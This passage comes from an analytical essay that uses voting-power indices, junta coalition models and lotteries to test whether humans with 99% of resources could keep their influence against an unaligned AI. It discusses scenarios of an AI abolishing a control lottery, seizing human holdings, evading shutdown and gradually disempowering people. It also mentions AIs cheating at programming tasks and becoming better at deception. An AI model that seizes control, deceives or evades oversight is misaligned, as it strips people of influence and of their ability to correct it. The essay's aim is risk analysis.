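Luxembourg's vote could never affect the result. Every other country had an even number of votes, so any group of them had an even total. If the total was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If it was 10 or less, Luxembourg could raise it only to 11. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four smallest groups that could pass a proposal, and none includes Luxembourg. The groups are the three big countries together and each pair of big countries with Belgium and the Netherlands. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) points out that the other five countries could have held every such vote without asking Luxembourg's opinion.

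The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change the result. The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose worked out the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, calculate it for the Council as follows:

1. Each of the six countries can vote yes or no, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible groups of yes-voters.
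2. Of these groups, 14 have at least 12 votes and therefore win.
3. A country is critical in a winning group if the group would lose without it. Germany belongs to 12 winning groups and is critical in 10. In the other two, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all vote yes and have 12 votes between them. Belgium belongs to 10 winning groups and is critical in six. Luxembourg belongs to seven and is never critical.
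4. If η is the number of groups in which a country is critical, its Banzhaf index is its own η divided by the sum of everyone's. The sum is 10 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 + 0 = 42, so Germany's index is 10/42, or about 24%. Belgium's is 6/42, or about 14%, and Luxembourg's is zero.

Luxembourg's voting power is also zero by other measures, including the Shapley–Shubik index reported in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015). This index measures how often each country would turn a coalition into a winning one if countries joined in random order.

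The treaty also had other voting rules. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, a qualified majority needed 12 votes from at least four countries. The three big countries then needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. To amend a Commission proposal, all six had to agree. The table shows the results of the same method for these rules and for an imaginary rule that requires 11 votes instead of 12.

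| | France, Germany and Italy, each | Belgium and the Netherlands, each | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the votes | 23.5% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Power when 12 votes are enough | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Power when 12 votes and four countries are needed | 21.4% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Power if 11 votes were enough | 22.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Power when all must agree | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

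Luxembourg has one vote in every row, but its power ranges from nothing to as much as Germany's. Lowering the threshold by one vote would have made it as powerful as Belgium. A country that wanted to keep its influence would therefore need to control the voting rule as well as its own votes. Christiano's imaginary parliament has the same problem, because its obscure rules favour some values over others.

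A powerless voter may not notice that she is powerless. If every country voted at random, Luxembourg would still be on the winning side half the time, because under Penrose's formula a voter who can never change the result has a 50% chance of agreeing with it. Likewise, an owner can't tell from many years of friendly court decisions whether she had any influence on the judges.

### Why voting power doesn't add up

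In *A Priori Voting Power* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two meanings of voting power, a voter's potential influence over the result and her expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Shares of the prize add up to the whole, but voters' influence over the result need not add up to a fixed total. In their history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) complain that researchers confused the two and "improperly" treated influence as something that can be transferred, added up and distributed.

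In the Council, France, Germany and Italy each have an index of about 24%, or 71% together. But if they always vote as a bloc, their 12 votes decide everything, so the bloc's index is 100%. Belgium and the Netherlands then have no power, like Luxembourg, even though they still have all their votes.

A party can even gain seats and lose all its influence. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a parliament of 100 members with four parties:

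- At first, party A has 42 seats, B has 24, C has 20 and D has 14. A can pass a law with any one of the others, and the others can pass one without A if all three agree. A's Banzhaf index is 50%, and each of the others has about 17%.
- Party B then breaks up. Half of its members join A, and the rest divide equally between C and D. C now has 26 seats, but A has 54 and can pass any law alone. C's index has fallen from 17% to zero.

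No one broke a rule or challenged C's right to its seats. A bank depositor doesn't face this danger, because her balance is worth the same even if two other customers marry and pool their savings.

Admitting new members can change every member's power as well. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) uses the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices to study how enlargement would change member states' power in today's Council. In an earlier enlargement, Greece's arrival left Luxembourg with the same voting power as Denmark and Ireland, even though those two countries each had one more vote than Luxembourg.

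These indices measure potential influence, not what happens in an actual vote. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of joining a coalition as equally likely, but real countries have regular allies and usually negotiate before they vote. This seriously limits the indices' use for predicting next month's decision, but it matters less for a group that hopes to hold influence for centuries, since it can't know who will be allied with whom by then.

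### A man with 45% of the power and no share

Votes have an effect because people follow the voting rules. A military junta may have no rule that protects a member's seat, and each member relies on the troops or supporters he brings. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this situation in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

Each person in the model has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the members' total power can throw out the others, who then get nothing. The remaining members may then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Once the expulsions stop, those still in the coalition divide the benefits in proportion to their power.

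In the model, a coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to take over. A person alone is always self-enforcing, because a coalition of one contains no smaller group. If more than one self-enforcing coalition could take over, the one with the least total power takes over, because that gives its members the biggest shares.

Suppose four generals, A, B, C and D, have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to take over.

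- D has only 10, so he can't take over alone.
- No pair is self-enforcing. One of the two always has more than half of the pair's power and would throw out the other.
- No group of three that includes D is self-enforcing either. The other two have at most 9 between them, so D would throw them both out.
- A, B and C have 12 together, which is enough. None of them has more than half of the 12, so none can take over from the other two alone. A and B could throw out C, but B would then throw out A, so A refuses. The same reasoning stops the other two pairs.

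A, B and C are therefore the only self-enforcing group that can take over from the four. The four can't stay together, because these three would do better without D. D had 45% of the power and ends up with nothing, while A's share rises from 14% to 3/12, or 25%.

D gets nothing with a power of 10, but he would have done better with much less. If he had 2, the total would be 14, and the weakest self-enforcing group that could take over would be A, B and D, with 9. D would get 2/9, or about 22%, and C, now the strongest, would get nothing. If D had 13, he would have more than half of the new total of 25 and could take everything.

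This result depends on D having no way to reassure the others. If he could hand half of his troops to a neutral commander, or if a court could hold him to a promise, they might let him stay. The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. It is more useful for understanding what happens when no institution protects anyone's place than for describing an ordinary parliament.

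Unity matters for a large group in this model too. A single player with 99% of the power could not be thrown out. But when many people have almost equal power, Acemoglu and his colleagues found that only coalitions of certain sizes are self-enforcing: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. If 99 humans and one AI had about 1% each, 63 of them would throw out the other 37. At least 36 of those thrown out would be human, and the AI might stay.

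### Rules that bring influence closer to a share

Luxembourg's case is extreme partly because the first Council was so small. When there are many members and none is very large, a country's voting power can come close to its share of the votes. Under the Treaty of Nice, which set the rules for a union of 25 countries, Germany had 9.0% of the votes and a Banzhaf index of 8.6%, and Denmark had 2.2% of the votes and an index of 2.3%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, with a threshold of 62%, so that citizens of every country would have about equal influence.

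Voting weights can't split influence between two parties in arbitrary proportions. Suppose humans vote as one bloc and an AI is the only other voter. If the humans can pass a proposal alone and the AI can't, the humans have all the power. If both must agree, each can block the other, so each has a power index of 50%. No choice of weights gives the humans 99% of the power and the AI 1%. Three voters allow a few more ways to split power, but *Voting Power* shows that vote shares of 48%, 37% and 15% still produce equal power under majority rule, because any two of the three voters can win.

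A company share combines a claim on money with a claim on decisions, but only the claim on money is always proportional to the holding. Someone with 49% of the ordinary shares receives 49% of any dividend but may lose every vote to a single owner with 51%. Some companies let shareholders put all their votes on a few candidates for the board. With nine places to fill, her 49% then guarantees her four directors, though the other five can still outvote them at every meeting. The majority could also reduce her percentage by issuing new shares to its friends. Company law often prevents this, but she would need a court to apply it.

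Proportional representation gives parties seats in line with their votes, but a minority with four ninths of the seats can still lose every vote in a parliament, just as it can on a board. The electoral law can also make a party's share of seats very different from its share of votes. In Turkey's 2002 election, only parties with at least 10% of the national vote could win seats as parties. One party got about 34% of the vote and almost two thirds of the seats, while nearly half of all voters chose parties that won none.

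A veto depends much less on other people's alliances. If the law already protects an owner's property and no new law can pass without her consent, her rivals gain nothing by combining. But a veto only lets her block changes. She can stop the legislature from abolishing her title, but she can't make the police evict a squatter or the government pay what it owes her. Giving everyone a veto also lets anyone demand large concessions in exchange for agreeing.

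Governments on the Council later had an unwritten veto, which depended on the other members' restraint. After France boycotted the Council for months in 1965, the six governments settled in January 1966 on a practice of negotiating further, instead of voting, when a country's very important interests were at stake. They didn't change the treaty's text. In 1982 the British government tried to use this veto to stop an increase in farm prices, but enough of the other governments voted for the increase that it passed.

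If a change needs a supermajority, a large enough minority can block it. Under a two-thirds rule, that takes slightly more than a third of the votes. In 1970 a minority in India's upper house narrowly blocked a change that would have ended payments to the country's princes. A group of owners could therefore lose most of its influence and still protect itself. However, changing the rule may take fewer votes than meeting it. In the US Senate, ending debate on a presidential nomination used to require 60 of the 100 votes. In November 2013 a simple majority reinterpreted the rule so that a simple majority was enough for most nominations.

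Federations go further by giving some decisions entirely to their member states. A state that makes its own land laws doesn't need the others' consent, so dividing authority by territory or subject can turn one indivisible decision into many separate ones. Rotation divides authority by time. Each of the six countries chaired the Council for six months in turn, so Luxembourg held the chair for as long as Germany did.

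States may also have guaranteed seats in the central legislature, like the two Senate seats that help to protect Alaska. These guarantees didn't help the southern states after the American Civil War. In December 1865, Congress refused to seat the senators and representatives they had elected. It later required most of these states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before they could be represented again. The Constitution still guaranteed each state an equal vote in the Senate, but the sitting senators decided when the southern states could use it.

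### Drawing lots

A lottery can give two parties influence in exactly the proportion they want. Suppose each person writes down a decision, someone draws one paper at random, and everyone follows the decision on it. A group with 99% of the papers has a 99% chance of deciding. If it divides them between two factions, their chances still add up to 99%. If the law allowed it, the group could sell some of the papers, and the buyer would get a matching chance. Alliances among the others don't matter, because combining two stacks of papers doesn't make a paper from either more likely to be drawn.

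The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when there are at least three options, lotteries of this kind are also the only voting rules that never reward anyone for lying about her preferences and never choose an option if there is another that everyone prefers. In ordinary elections, by contrast, a voter may do better by abandoning a favourite who can't win.

Real institutions use lotteries mostly for less important choices. Under the 1957 treaty, a lottery decided which three of the first seven judges on the Community's court would serve three years instead of six, so that later terms would be staggered. The governments could reappoint those three. Few people would accept a lottery for a decision that could ruin them, because even if each side's chance of winning matches its share, the winner decides the whole outcome.

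A lottery for control is dangerous if the winner can change the rules. Suppose humans hold 99% of the tickets in a yearly lottery and an AI holds 1%. If human winners always keep the lottery but the AI would abolish it and take permanent control, the AI has an even chance of taking over within 69 years and will almost certainly do so eventually. If human winners would also abolish the lottery, the first draw decides who gets permanent control, and humans have a 99% chance of winning it. Neither side has a lasting share in either case.

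People could avoid this by limiting each draw to one small decision, such as who chairs a committee this year. But somebody would have to stop a winner who went beyond the limit. The losers would also have to accept the result of a fair draw, even when they had most of the money and weapons and cared a great deal about the decision.

### A narrower premise

If premise 5 means that influence can never be divided, kept or transferred like property, it is false. Vassals held courts and soldiers in their own right, states within a federation use powers that the others can't direct, and a lottery passes every test for a share as long as people follow its rules.

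Each of these arrangements depends on somebody to uphold it, as a defender of the premise can point out, but by premises 1 and 2 so does a bank deposit. If needing enforcement disqualifies a seat on a council, it also disqualifies money, and premise 5 adds nothing to the objection. Some arrangements also last without an outside enforcer. A federation may last because each state expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it up, just as property can last without police when nobody gains by stealing.

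Influence still differs from money in two ways. Even when everyone follows the rules, other people can form an alliance that makes a party's votes worthless, and a bank balance isn't exposed to this. A party's influence is also insecure in a way its formal share doesn't show, because the share depends on others to protect it. A shareholder may rely on a court to protect her vote, and the court may rely on a constitution that legislators can amend, or on soldiers who decide which government to obey. She might acquire a protected share at any of these levels, but it would be useful only while the people at the next level left the arrangement alone. At the last level, no further institution can guarantee her share, so she has to rely on having enough allies or on nobody wanting to upset the arrangement.

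Premise 5 therefore holds only in a weaker form. People can hold shares of influence, but these shares are less secure than they look. A group with 99% of the votes would usually have all of the influence as long as it stayed united. But if the group split, or its share of the votes fell below half, it could go from winning every vote to losing every vote. A fall from 51% to 49% of the votes could let its rivals decide what its money was worth, whereas the same fall in its share of the world's money would make it only slightly poorer.

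## Does dependence on enforcement defeat the strategy-stealing assumption?

An unaligned AI that wanted to keep its money safe could lobby ministers, do favours for judges and make itself useful to the police. Humans who copied only the way it earned money might end up rich but unprotected. But Christiano's assumption is about flexible influence, and money is only the easiest kind to copy, so he could reply that humans can copy the lobbying too. He could add that the AI needs enforcement as much as humans do, and that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority.

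### Copying the AI's politics

In the comments under his post, Christiano suggested that a person might give an aligned AI a broader instruction than to start a car company. It would be something more like making her money and then making sure she stayed in control of the company and its profits, or better still, acquiring influence she could use to get what she wanted. If a rival were winning over the regulators, an AI with those instructions would try to win them back or move the company somewhere safer.

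Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone failed to recognize a valuable resource, since useful resources include reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take years to develop. Christiano answered that if people expected other agents' resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI would do better to gather the same resources. Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because someone playing chess against a much stronger program may know that it is getting into better positions but can respond only by letting another program choose every move. Politics may be similar, since an owner may know that a rival has more friends in the ministry without knowing how the rival made them.

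Suppose her AI does know how. Owners may then need influence over the courts (premise 4 of the objection) and still keep their share, because they can acquire that influence by the same methods as their rivals. The first four premises could then all be true, and only premise 5, that nobody can hold influence over an institution as a share, would still threaten the assumption.

But on this reading, the 99% is a share of influence, which a balance sheet doesn't measure. Suppose humans own 99% of the world's wealth, but governments rely on the unaligned AI to run their tax offices and plan their police patrols, so officials are reluctant to cross it. Suppose this gives the AI a fifth of all influence over the future. Copying its strategies perfectly would then preserve 80% for the humans. The 19-point gap between their wealth and their influence would have existed from the start, and anyone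 who measured only wealth would have missed it. Taylor's theorem doesn't help with this, because it counts players, and nobody knows how to convert a judge's favor into a number of players.

Humans' share of wealth could also understate their influence. People now hold nearly all the posts in courts, parliaments and military headquarters, and no AI has a vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this could change. AI systems already help to draft contracts, and in future they might draft legislation, interpret laws and decide cases. An estimate of humans' share of influence that is correct this year could therefore be badly wrong in twenty years.

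Officials listen to those they need, and this kind of influence is especially hard to copy. A retired human can't become necessary by imitating a machine that officials need. Humans with aligned AI could compete, because if the unaligned AI offered to run the tax office cheaply, their AI could offer to do it for less. But the government would then need the owners of the aligned AI, who might be only a few hundred people. Christiano's claim is about humans' total influence, so it could be true even if those few hundred people had nearly all of it.

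### When both sides need the same courts

An AI's wealth needs protection too, and an AI is in a worse legal position than a human owner because it cannot currently own anything. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs with no legitimate way to pursue their goals would have an incentive to become ever better at deception and evasion. Under today's law, an AI that controlled 1% of the world's resources would have to hide them or control them through a person or company that legally owned them. If a court found out, it would treat the resources as someone else's.

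A breakdown of enforcement therefore wouldn't necessarily favour the AI. Whether it did would depend on each side's retained fraction, the part of a holding's value that its holder would still command without outside enforcement. Suppose humans hold 99 and the AI holds 1, and that humans would keep a fraction h of their holdings and the AI a fraction a. The humans' share of what remained would be

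99h / (99h + a).

The fractions in the table are invented.

| Humans keep | The AI keeps | What remains, humans to AI | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.9 to 0.1 | 99% |
| 50% | 100% | 49.5 to 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 100% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.99 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.099 to 1 | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.9 to 0.01 | 99.9% |

If enforcement collapses and humans and the AI keep equal fractions of what they held, the split stays at 99 to 1. If humans keep 1% of their holdings and the AI keeps all of its own, the two sides end up about even. Humans lose their majority only if the AI keeps a fraction more than 99 times theirs, but a much smaller gap still noticeably reduces their share. If the AI keeps ten times as large a fraction, its share rises from 1% to about 9%. The arithmetic is the same in Christiano's example, where humans devote only a tenth of their resources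 to the long run. He regards the AI's gain there as a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the competition works afterwards. A collapse of enforcement could do more lasting damage, because humans would have to defend what they had left against further theft.

A hundredfold gap would be extreme, since it would require the AI's 1% to consist of things like defended factories, power stations and stocks of spare parts, and the humans' 99% to be almost entirely deposits, shares and rented property. The gap could also favour humans, as in the last row of the table. For example, a data centre can't replace its chips without a chip factory, which farmers don't need to grow food. Christiano points out that values implemented in machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be a greater or a lesser weakness than people's dependence on ecosystems.

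The table leaves out anything the AI might seize from humans. If humans kept only 1% of their holdings and the AI seized the rest, the AI would have 1 + 98.01 = 99.01 and humans would have 0.99, so the two sides would have roughly swapped shares.

Christiano's 99% is an expected share, so even a small chance of collapse reduces it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collapse that leaves humans and the AI about equal, and that humans otherwise keep 99%. Their expected share is then about 94%, or about 89% if the AI would also take over what they lost.

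An AI's need for courts protects humans only if the AI can't get its claims honoured without human courts. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looks for a way to create that dependence. He grants that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on laws, contracts and property rights surviving, so he wants AIs to find it in their own interest to work within those laws. He thinks they would at first, because humans own the computers, the factories and the power supply. Companies run largely by AIs could in theory build their own civilisation in the desert, but they could grow much faster by leasing car factories from humans. This incentive would weaken as AIs acquired their own factories.

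Patel compares humans in such an economy to American pensioners. He estimates that roughly 20% of a six-figure income goes to old people, and workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, but he says they might leave if the tax rate were 99%. Humans could end up taking about that much in Christiano's scenario, because if AIs did all the work without wages and owned 1% of the capital, humans would collect 99% of the income. AIs might then want to change who owned what, even if they wanted to keep the courts.

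### Stopping the AI instead of copying it

At the end of his post, Christiano says that a large coalition of humans can do more than strategy-stealing, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly commented that humans with 99% of the resources could do better than keeping their share, for example by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI.

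Humans can sometimes counter a strategy even when copying it would be useless. For example, if an AI threatens to destroy the world, humans gain nothing by making the same threat, but they may be able to disarm the AI.

Shutting down an AI takes the cooperation of many people, though. Suppose it runs on rented computers in three countries and earns money by selling software. Somebody has to find out that it is unaligned. A government needs the legal authority to shut it down, a court may have to agree, and the cloud companies have to comply. If one of them refuses, the police have to go in, and the other two governments have to act before the AI moves its operations. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models in June 2026, the company disagreed but obeyed. A company that expected nobody to enforce such an order would be much less likely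 to obey it.

Owners can't stop an AI merely by owning most of the world, because they need enforcers who will act for them. If they have such enforcers, their property is probably fairly safe already, but if they have lost them to the AI, they have no means of stopping it.

The owners also have to act together. In an invented example, 99 people own one unit each, and each will lose 0.1 units if an unaligned AI grows. Stopping it costs 5 units, which is worthwhile for the group because together they would save 9.9, but nobody would spend 5 to save 0.1 alone. A tax of about 0.05 units per person would pay for it if they had a government willing to collect the tax and spend it on stopping the AI.

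Christiano thinks that people who want flexible influence have reasonable ways to coordinate. They could hold lotteries to concentrate their influence, divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly, vote to overrule certain uses of resources, or rely on parties they all trust. He says many of these work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences or trust one another to behave decently. Wei Dai, who was uncertain, replied that coordination could be hard even in the long run and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. These methods also need someone to enforce the result, for instance by making the losers of a lottery hand over what they staked.

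People might also not see an AI's growing influence as something to stop. A reader of Patel's essay suggested that AIs could change the system legally, by objecting in court to supporting retired humans. To stop this, a majority would have to treat a lawful gain in influence as a harm. Some humans would probably also side with the AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies building AI have an incentive to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits, and that states compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. Companies and countries with such incentives are part of the 99%, but may not join the coalition that is supposed to stop the AI.

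### States that no longer need their citizens

Humans can therefore rely on lobbying or on stopping the AI only if enforcers still have reason to work with them. Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed case for expecting that reason to disappear. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or going on strike, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. They think this need may matter more but is hard to notice because we have never seen an institution that didn't need people.

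A government can't treat its army and police too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Replacing these people with machines could weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government shut down protests before they put any pressure on it.

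This could happen even if every AI did what its operators asked. A government might automate its tax office, police and legal drafting one at a time, each for a good reason, until it had little need for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

Automation would also undermine Christiano's reason for thinking that companies are weak, which was that most of their influence goes into wages and dividends. If machines did all of a company's work, it would pay no wages. Its shareholders could still receive dividends, but only if someone could make the managers pay them.

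Payments from the state could make people more dependent on it, whereas taxpayers have something the state needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistributing wealth from AI would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same point about a universal basic income. Workers can refuse a low offer, but people with no labour to withhold couldn't stop the government from halving their payments. They would need some substitute for a strike, such as the kill switches that Trammell and Ho discuss.

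Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. According to *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, studies comparing many countries since the 1970s have found that control of natural resources helps sustain authoritarian government.

Individual countries fit the theory less well. Oil's share of Kuwait's government revenue rose from 88.7% in 2003/4 to 93.2% in 2007/8, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American think tank. On the simplest version of the theory, Kuwait should have become more autocratic, but the think tank concluded that Kuwait's politics did not fit this prediction. *Reformers and the Rentier State* (Moritz, 2018) draws on 135 interviews with citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, and disputes the idea that governments there could reliably buy off dissent with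 oil and gas money.

These cases don't test the full argument, because Gulf states have needed little tax from their citizens but have still needed people to run ministries and serve in the police. An automated state would need neither the taxes nor the people. The evidence is also about political representation rather than property, and a ruler can ignore his subjects' opinions but still protect their houses, perhaps because he wants foreign investors to trust him.

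One reader of Patel's essay thought that a state could go on redistributing wealth from AI only if humans kept a very large influence over it. He saw few if any examples of a group keeping its political power after losing all its economic power. He was not reassured that the US government can govern Apple, because the government depends on an economy in which people still do most of the work. Millidge is more optimistic in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), his essay about the aristocracy. He expects human political power on and near Earth to outlast human economic power, and welfare states to pass some of the AI economy's surplus on to people who no longer work. His forecast relies on an existing trend towards larger welfare states, but those states have grown while governments needed workers.

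*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique published in August, examines two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI companies need chip factories, power stations and investors who expect to be repaid. If a government stopped protecting owners before it could run all of this without them, it might halt the AI progress that was making them unnecessary.

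### Aligned AI and insecure owners

People who expect humans to lose their property to AI often disagree about whether the cause would be bad alignment or bad enforcement. It helps to ask what they would expect if every AI did what its developers intended.

One essayist mocks the expectation that shares in AI companies will buy galaxies. He thinks a superintelligent AI would respect human contracts about as much as people respect a dog's claim to the trees it has marked. Several such AIs might honour one another's claims, but humans would be left out. This is mostly a worry about alignment, since he expects the AI to want the universe for itself. But he also thinks that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. In that case, humans might keep their influence as a group while the largest shareholders lost most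 of theirs.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, but that property might survive if AI was aligned the way companies now attempt. Companies write a specification of how an AI should behave, including that it obey national law, and train it to comply. If this kept working, politicians could ask very capable AIs for advice on managing the transition, and the new system of government would grow out of the old one. Rich officials and company owners would want to preserve the existing order, and others would have little time to overthrow it. Alexander presented this as one possibility among several.

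Other readers disagreed about alignment, objecting that current AIs don't reliably follow their specifications, for example when they cheat at programming tasks. Another reader accepted, for the sake of argument, that AIs would follow instructions, and asked who would give the instructions. Ordinary shareholders can't edit them, so their property would survive only at the discretion of the executives and officials who can. This argument applies premise 3 of the objection, that a lasting share depends on continued recognition, to a case where the enforcers are the people who control the AIs.

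Alexander answered that the head of an AI company couldn't seize control without help from other powerful people, who might keep using money for the same reasons people use it now. He cited a scenario in which investors become billionaires and trillionaires but all rank below the small circle of people who control the AIs. Owners would then keep their property but have very little say over the future, so Christiano could be wrong about influence even if Alexander was right that property would survive.

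The essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, on the blog No Set Gauge, argues that wealth would matter more once AI had taken over people's work. Alexander explains in his summary on Astral Codex Ten why this could make inequality permanent. Nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, and everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Someone who began with nine times her neighbour's wealth would always have nine times as much. This is strategy-stealing among humans, since each investor copies the best available strategy and keeps her share.

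The essay also argues that states would have much less reason to care about people once AI could run their economies and armies. This is hard to reconcile with permanent fortunes unless states have some other reason to protect the rich. The essay's reason is that governments and companies competing to use AI would have to woo the owners of capital. But a government wouldn't need to woo them if it could take the data centres and run them just as well.

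In Millidge's forecast, by contrast, owners lose their share even though enforcement works perfectly. If humans own all the capital and lease it to independent AIs, they can keep every gain only by charging each AI the most it would be willing to pay. They can't know that figure in a new and fast-changing industry, so some AIs pay less, save the difference and invest it. Better courts wouldn't prevent this, because the AIs break no rules. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* instead recommends not building AIs that pursue long-term aims of their own.

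Kulveit's 2026 essay on economists' forecasts relies mainly on the first two premises. Kulveit also calculates that if a forecast depends on ten unstated assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which real assumptions seldom are. Still, it counts against the objection as well as against the economists. Five independent premises, each 60% likely, have only about an 8% chance of all being true. A defender of the objection can raise that chance by weakening the premises, but weaker premises show less about whether humans would lose their share.
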